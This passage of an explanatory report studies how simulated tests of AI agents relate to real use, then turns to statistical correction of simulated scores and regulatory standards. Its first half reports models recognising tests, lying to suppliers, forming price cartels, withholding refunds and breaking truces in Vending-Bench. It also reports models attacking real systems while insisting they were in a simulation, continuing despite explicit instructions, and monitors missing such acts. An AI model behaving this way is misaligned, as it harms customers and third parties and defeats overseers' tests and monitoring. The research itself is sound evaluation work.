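A second measure is how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent from an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The drop doesn't prove that Sol noticed fewer tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

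Researchers also check a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works, for the belief that it is being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The model also mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, but Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour.

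Researchers can suppress the part of a model's activations that represents being in a test and see whether its conduct changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, misconduct increased, especially cooperation with harmful requests, according to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. By contrast, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preservation in either of the two models it tested this way. The effect evidently depends on the model and the kind of misconduct, so developers can't apply one standard correction to every score.

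Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios, which included blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them so often, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025). Transformer reports that Apollo similarly told OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

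The simulated vending business described earlier has produced some of the best-known cases of misconduct. In its Arena version, models compete for customers and can email one another.

Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought from no one else, although it had also ordered from competitors, and got a 40 per cent discount. At the end of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes, according to Claude World. In Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later, Futurism reports.

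Behaviour did not improve steadily in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels and no deception, but also lower earnings. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 then invented a rival quote to get a better price from a supplier. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, the chance of Fable leading by at least that much would be about 5 per cent. Fable also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but after adjusting for that, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double.

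TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. The model had noted that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later proposed price floors.

Agents could succeed without misconduct. GPT-5.5 refunded its customers and still earned more in Arena than Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds. Fable finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

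### Role play or a forecast

One interpretation is that this behavior has no bearing on real business, because the instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to increase its bank balance and the customers don't exist. A person who bluffs at poker may still be honest at work. Some transcripts support this view. In one, Fable considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The philosopher Henry Shevlin told Sky News (*Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026) that models know about testing, and that the final stages of training usually make released models much harder to push into such scheming. This is only partly reassuring, since Opus 4.6 was itself a released model.

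On the other reading, the transcripts show what the model will do when given a profit target. Fable called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If Fable had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, fraud would have been as acceptable as a cartel. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how detectable an act is rather than how harmful. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

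The transcripts can't settle the question, because a remark about the simulation may be an excuse for a decision the model would have made anyway. A better experiment would change only what the agent believes. For example, half the runs could include convincing evidence that the customers are real people. If refunds rose sharply in those runs, the simulated figure would be a poor forecast for a real shop. Researchers have run experiments like this, but on cybersecurity tests.

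### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, its models gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. When Anthropic published a first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote.

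During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the task history. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent during the incident. An internal research model showed a weaker bias of the same kind, with corresponding figures of 66 and 31 per cent.

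Not every incident involved an agent mistaking a real environment for a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from the edited point.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
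|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Said it might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but went on with its plan about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | Abandoned its original route in every run, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the setting was real, neutral or simulated | Stopped in 100%, 14% and 0% of runs |
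| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Accessed the system in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was forbidden | Accessed it in 23% of runs |

The belief therefore made a large difference to the research model, but Opus 4.7 responded mainly to whether it had permission. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Its earlier actions also affected whether it stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the latest message, but 40 per cent when the reminder was three turns old.

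Järviniemi and colleagues studied a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and a real software developer. In simulated follow-up runs, they added up to 16 facts to the model's summary of its work to indicate that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 facts, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it continued in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

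They call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the developer was an AI, although many human developers use such assistants.

### Whether simulated misconduct is harmless

The incidents weaken the argument that misconduct doesn't matter if the agent thought it was in a simulation. The argument holds only if the agent behaves better when it thinks a setting is real and reliably recognises real settings. Mythos 5 often met neither condition. The research model behaved very differently depending on whether it believed a setting was real, but it had mistaken the real internet for a copy.

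Such mistakes could matter even if they are rare. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. In 89 per cent of runs in their own simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it received were fabricated. If an agent had both rates and one in 1,000 of its runs was simulated, then in a million runs it would identify about 890 simulations and mistake about 7,600 real settings for simulations. About nine in ten of its claims to be in a simulation would be wrong.

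The argument that simulators can overstate real-world harm is stronger for newer models. When Anthropic recreated the incidents in a simulator, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If these models recognise real settings and behave better there, the simulated rates overstate how often they would do harm in real use. The table compares Anthropic's results with AISI's tests of similar behaviour.

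| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful act (%) | AISI: attack reached its last stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 1 |

The rates in the two tests are far apart, partly because AISI counted only the last stage and Anthropic's scenarios were designed to provoke misconduct. Opus 4.8 also ran out of working memory in most of AISI's runs, which may have lowered its rate. Still, Mythos 5 was by far the worst in both tests and Opus 4.8 was second worst, while the other two models differed little. As with two traffic simulators, this agreement could come from shared errors, because both organisations used versions of the same testing tool.

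Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the improvement since Mythos 5 reflects better behaviour or a better ability to spot the test.

### Realism and deployment records

A more realistic simulator gives an agent fewer reasons to suspect a test. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation starts from real conversations and has a new model write the next reply. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones to be tests, but recognised traditional benchmarks nearly every time.

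OpenAI also compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. AI Brief (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the method forecasts ten cases of some misconduct per 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would put the real number at about 7 or 15. This accuracy is useful for rare events, but the method had mixed results compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

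Replaying ordinary use also rarely produces unusual situations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be absent from a sample of 1.3 million about 88 per cent of the time. The incidents required a rare combination of a long task, a configuration error and often no legitimate way to finish. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had mixed signs of reality and simulation and no intended solution.

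Making a simulator more realistic can't make an agent safe if the agent behaves well only when it can tell what is real. As simulations become harder to recognise, an agent may more easily mistake reality for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to make this mistake because so many of their training environments are simulated. Such an agent needs to learn to behave acceptably in both simulated and real settings, and a realistic simulator can help test whether it has.

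Records of real use involve no simulator for the agent to recognise, but they include only detected misconduct. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. METR (2026), which tests AI models, warns that a sharp fall in observed misconduct could mean that models have learned to evade detection. If monitors caught half of an older model's incidents and a tenth of a newer one's, 50 recorded incidents for the older model and 10 for the newer one would each correspond to 100 real incidents.

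Unpaid refunds would be easier to check than most kinds of misconduct, because customers complain about them. Andon Labs could let the same model issue refunds at a real vending machine and in Vending-Bench, then compare the share of valid claims it pays in each. If Opus 5 paid nearly all of them at the real machine, the $8.54 would look like role play. If it ignored them there too, the simulator would have predicted a real failure.

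## Using a few real trials to correct simulated scores

A company that runs the same model at a real vending machine and in Vending-Bench can measure the difference between the real and simulated scores and use it to correct the simulated score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine a few real measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. In agent testing, simulated scores take the place of the predictions.

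### How the correction works

Suppose engineers want to know how often a robot arm will put away a cup. They run the arm on n real tables, copy each table into the simulator and run the arm there too. They then simulate N further tables. Their estimate of the real success rate is

(average of the N simulated scores) + (average of real minus simulated score over the n pairs).

Suppose the arm succeeds on 60 per cent of 10,000 simulated tables. On 50 paired tables, it succeeds 32 times in simulation (64 per cent) and 25 times in reality (50 per cent). The estimate of its real success rate is 60 + (50 − 64) = 46 per cent. This is lower than the real trials alone give, because the arm's higher simulated success rate on the 50 tables suggests that they were slightly easier than usual.

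The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, because the second term removes any consistent error. A bad simulator only makes it less precise. With Y for the real score and F for the simulated one, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

Running more simulated trials shrinks only the first term. To gauge the second, suppose N is so large that the first is negligible, and the success rate is near 50 per cent in both settings, so that a trial scored 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25. If real and simulated results have a correlation of ρ across trials, the variance of their difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2ρ × 0.25, or 0.5(1 − ρ).

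With a correlation of 0.8, the arm gets the same result in both settings on 90 per cent of the tables. The variance of the difference is 0.1, so the estimate from 50 pairs has a variance of 0.1/50 = 0.002. Without the simulator, the engineers would need 125 real trials to match that. With a correlation of 0.4, the results agree on 70 per cent of the tables and the variance of the difference is 0.3. The estimate from 50 pairs is then only as precise as one from about 42 real trials, so the engineers would get a better estimate by ignoring the simulator. In this example, the simulator helps only if the correlation is above 0.5.

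### Giving the simulator a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem with a weight λ on the simulated scores:

real average + λ × (simulated average over the N tables − simulated average over the n pairs).

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses the real trials alone. When N is very large, the best weight is the covariance of Y and F divided by the variance of F, which here equals the correlation ρ. The variance of the estimate then falls to (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n. With a correlation of 0.4, the 50 real trials now give the same precision as about 60 real trials used alone, and with a correlation of 0.8, the same as about 139.

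However, the engineers have to estimate the best weight from the same few real trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as a result, the weighted method beats using the real trials alone for normally distributed scores only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 trials and 0.14 for 50. Using the same trials to choose the weight and to make the estimate also tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the trials, making the estimate on the other, and then swapping the halves, but this raises the threshold for 20 trials to 0.35. The claim in *PPI++* that the method always improves on real data alone therefore holds only when there are many real trials, and engineers need the method least in that case.

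The correction can also help rank agents. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that it takes about 356 real trials per policy to tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If real and simulated scores had equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and simulation were unlimited, about 142 pairs of real and simulated trials per policy would be enough, even without weighting the simulated scores.

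### Correlation across trials and across agents

The high correlations that robotics researchers report usually compare the average scores of several policies, so they don't show how much a paired trial improves the estimate. Suppose three policies succeed on 20, 50 and 80 per cent of tables, both in simulation and in reality. The correlation across policies is 1. But if the tables where the middle policy fails in simulation are unrelated to those where it fails in reality, its correlation across trials is 0. The unweighted correction then doubles the variance compared with using the real trials alone, so 50 real trials give only the precision that 25 would give without it.

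Conversely, a simulator may predict which tables are hard for each policy but rank the policies incorrectly because it favours one by 15 points. Paired trials with each policy would remove that bias.

*BWM* (2026) calculates its correlation from average results on six tasks. *Beckmann World Models* (2026), which compares a learned simulator with a conventional one, calculates its correlation from seven policy averages, although each average comes from 300 paired trials that could also be used to calculate a correlation across trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that its correlation became steadier when the researchers simulated 200 starting positions. Averaging results is sensible for ranking policies, but it removes the variation between trials that the correction depends on.

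### Savings in robot and vehicle tests

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied their version of the method, SureSim, to a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, they simulated 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one and averaged the results.

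In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the weighted version for cars and a four-legged robot. The table shows how the gain depended on the correlation.

| Test | Source | Pairs | Extra simulated trials | Correlation across trials | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | Badithela and colleagues | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| π0, four starting positions | Badithela and colleagues | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
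| π0, three starting positions | Badithela and colleagues | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections | Luo and colleagues | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 138 pairs worth 807 real trials |
| Four-legged robot | Luo and colleagues | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The third row shows that simulated scores can be close to real ones on average and still be of little use. Without the hardest starting position, π0 averaged 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation. But its few real failures were unrelated to its simulated ones, so the difference between the real and simulated scores varied more (0.029) than the real scores did (0.014).

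The savings in the first two rows are smaller than the variance formula implies. Under that formula, with unlimited simulation, 60 pairs for the tomato policy would be worth about 116 real trials. SureSim gives up part of this gain to guarantee that its intervals are valid for any number of trials. Badithela and colleagues tested an approach like Luo and colleagues', using one simulator in place of reality. The approach's intervals missed the true value more often as the team added simulated trials.

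SureSim's guarantee requires the extra simulated trials to come from the same mix of objects as the pairs. Badithela and colleagues took the objects for their extra trials from a digital library, leaving out types with no counterpart in the real set. In the second row of the table, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library ones. If the library objects are simply harder, the correction wrongly adjusts for the real objects being easier than usual, lowering the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78.

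The result for cars is the most impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The simulator reconstructed recorded drives and ran the driving policy that had made them, and the measure was the closest distance to another vehicle. A correlation of 0.995 is less surprising here than it would be for a robot grasping unfamiliar objects. The simulator ran 919 drives in total, so even a perfect simulator could not have made the 138 pairs worth more than 919 real trials.

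For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used up to 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say matching the result without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure excludes the pairs used for training. Overall, the variance fell by about 6 per cent, equivalent to roughly a dozen extra tests.

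Exact pairs are sometimes impossible, for example when the positions of blocks on a real table can't be measured precisely. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to predict success from a picture of the starting layout, using 5,000 simulated attempts by one policy and 100 real attempts by another. Replacing the simulated score with the network's prediction made the estimate of the real success rate more precise. Their largest gain, a 38.4 per cent reduction in variance, came from a driving test that used simulated driving in place of real driving.

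Only one of these projects checked its corrected estimates against a large number of real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tested two policies on grasping a letter-shaped object. For each policy, it made three estimates, each from 20 pairs and 1,000 simulated attempts, and compared them with the results of 300 real trials.

| | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real trials alone (%) | 75, 55, 75 | 65, 65, 55 |
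| Corrected estimate (%) | 70, 66, 71 | 57, 57, 62 |
| 300 real trials (%) | 65.0 | 60.3 |

The corrected estimates varied much less and ranked π0.5 first every time, while the real trials alone ranked π0 first in the second set. Accuracy improved less than consistency did, with the largest error for π0.5 falling from 10 points to 6. Three repetitions are few, and even 300 real trials per policy don't firmly establish that π0.5 is better.

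Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that these methods don't turn abundant simulation into proportionally better estimates. The variance formula supports this objection. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, 50 real trials can't give a more precise estimate than 139 real trials would alone, however much simulation is added. They propose a different way of using simulators, but for a developer who can run only 50 trials, the precision of up to 139 is still a large gain.

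### Unrepresentative trials and rare events

The correction assumes that the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions the agent will meet in use. Suppose a simulator overrates a delivery robot by 5 points on dry days and by 25 on wet ones, and 30 per cent of days are wet, so that it overrates the robot by 11 points on average. If engineers run all their real trials on dry days, they subtract only 5 points, and the corrected score is still 6 points too high. More dry-day trials would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this error. If the engineers include some wet days and know how common they are, they can weight the trials to match.

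Luo and colleagues acknowledge that companies often collect data from unusually interesting or dangerous situations. Similarly, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests ways of choosing the most informative real trials within a budget of 100. Trials chosen this way help engineers find where a policy fails, but engineers would have to reweight them before using them in the correction.

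The trials must also be independent. Ten attempts with each of ten objects make 100 trials, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about new objects, the relevant count is the number of objects.

Rare failures are harder to correct for. Suppose an agent causes an accident in one of every 1,000 real trials and one of every 10,000 simulated ones. Fifty pairs of real and simulated trials have a 95 per cent chance of including no real accident. The measured difference is then almost certainly zero, so the corrected estimate stays at about one in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. Because the difference doesn't vary within the sample, the usual formula also gives a very narrow interval around this estimate. SureSim's intervals would stay wide because they allow for outcomes that haven't yet occurred. They would reflect the uncertainty better, but the engineers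 still wouldn't know how often accidents happen.

### What regulators require of a simulator

An average score alone can't show that a driverless car is safe, so vehicle regulators also look at how the manufacturer built and tested its simulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) devotes part of an annex to the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the models and data it uses. The manufacturer must document what the toolchain can do, how closely it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions under test.

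On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), simulated tests can support an application if the manufacturer has validated the virtual environment. The manufacturer must also make an evidence-based case that the car is safe, and monitor and report on cars in use. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for a companion regulation, requires simulated, track and road tests together, so a simulated result isn't enough on its own. A draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *unece grva adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* required manufacturers to show that their track and road tests were credible too. This makes sense because a track test in good weather can be as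 unrepresentative as a simulation.

In some fields, regulators have not yet decided how accurate simulations must be. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports on a workshop about allowing simulated tests under other vehicle rules. The participants still had to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and how to handle uncertainty.

Other industries have similar standards. NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The 2008 version rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including its validation, its input data, its record of past use and the qualifications of the people who run it. Under V&V 40, the engineering society ASME's standard for medical device models, a model needs more evidence when a decision relies heavily on it or a wrong decision could do serious harm. By that principle,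 a simulated score that helps a laboratory choose three policies to try on a real arm needs much less evidence than one that replaces the real trial.

### What benchmarks publish

Agent benchmarks usually publish far less than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that RoboArena, the ranking behind several of the robot correlations, draws on thousands of real attempts but gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The Colosseum, a simulated benchmark with hundreds of test settings, used a single random seed to train and test each policy and gave no confidence intervals. *Physical AI* cites an audit of LIBERO, another robot benchmark, that found many reported improvements were not statistically significant. Some benchmarks, such as Vending-Bench 2, do better by giving a margin with each average, although Vending-Bench 2's margin covers only the variation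 between simulated runs.

Even without a regulator's full set of documents, a benchmark would be much more useful if it published the real and simulated result of every paired trial, along with how the researchers chose the conditions. Readers could then calculate the correlation across trials, the best weight and a corrected score. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell whether one simulator has a higher correlation than another, and concludes that this is a job for a shared benchmark rather than a single paper.

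The paired real and simulated trials would still have to include the agent being evaluated, because a simulator's error can differ between agents. For example, the tau-bench trials with human customers could correct GPT-5.2's simulated score, but a company with a different agent would have to run that agent with people on a random sample of the tasks.
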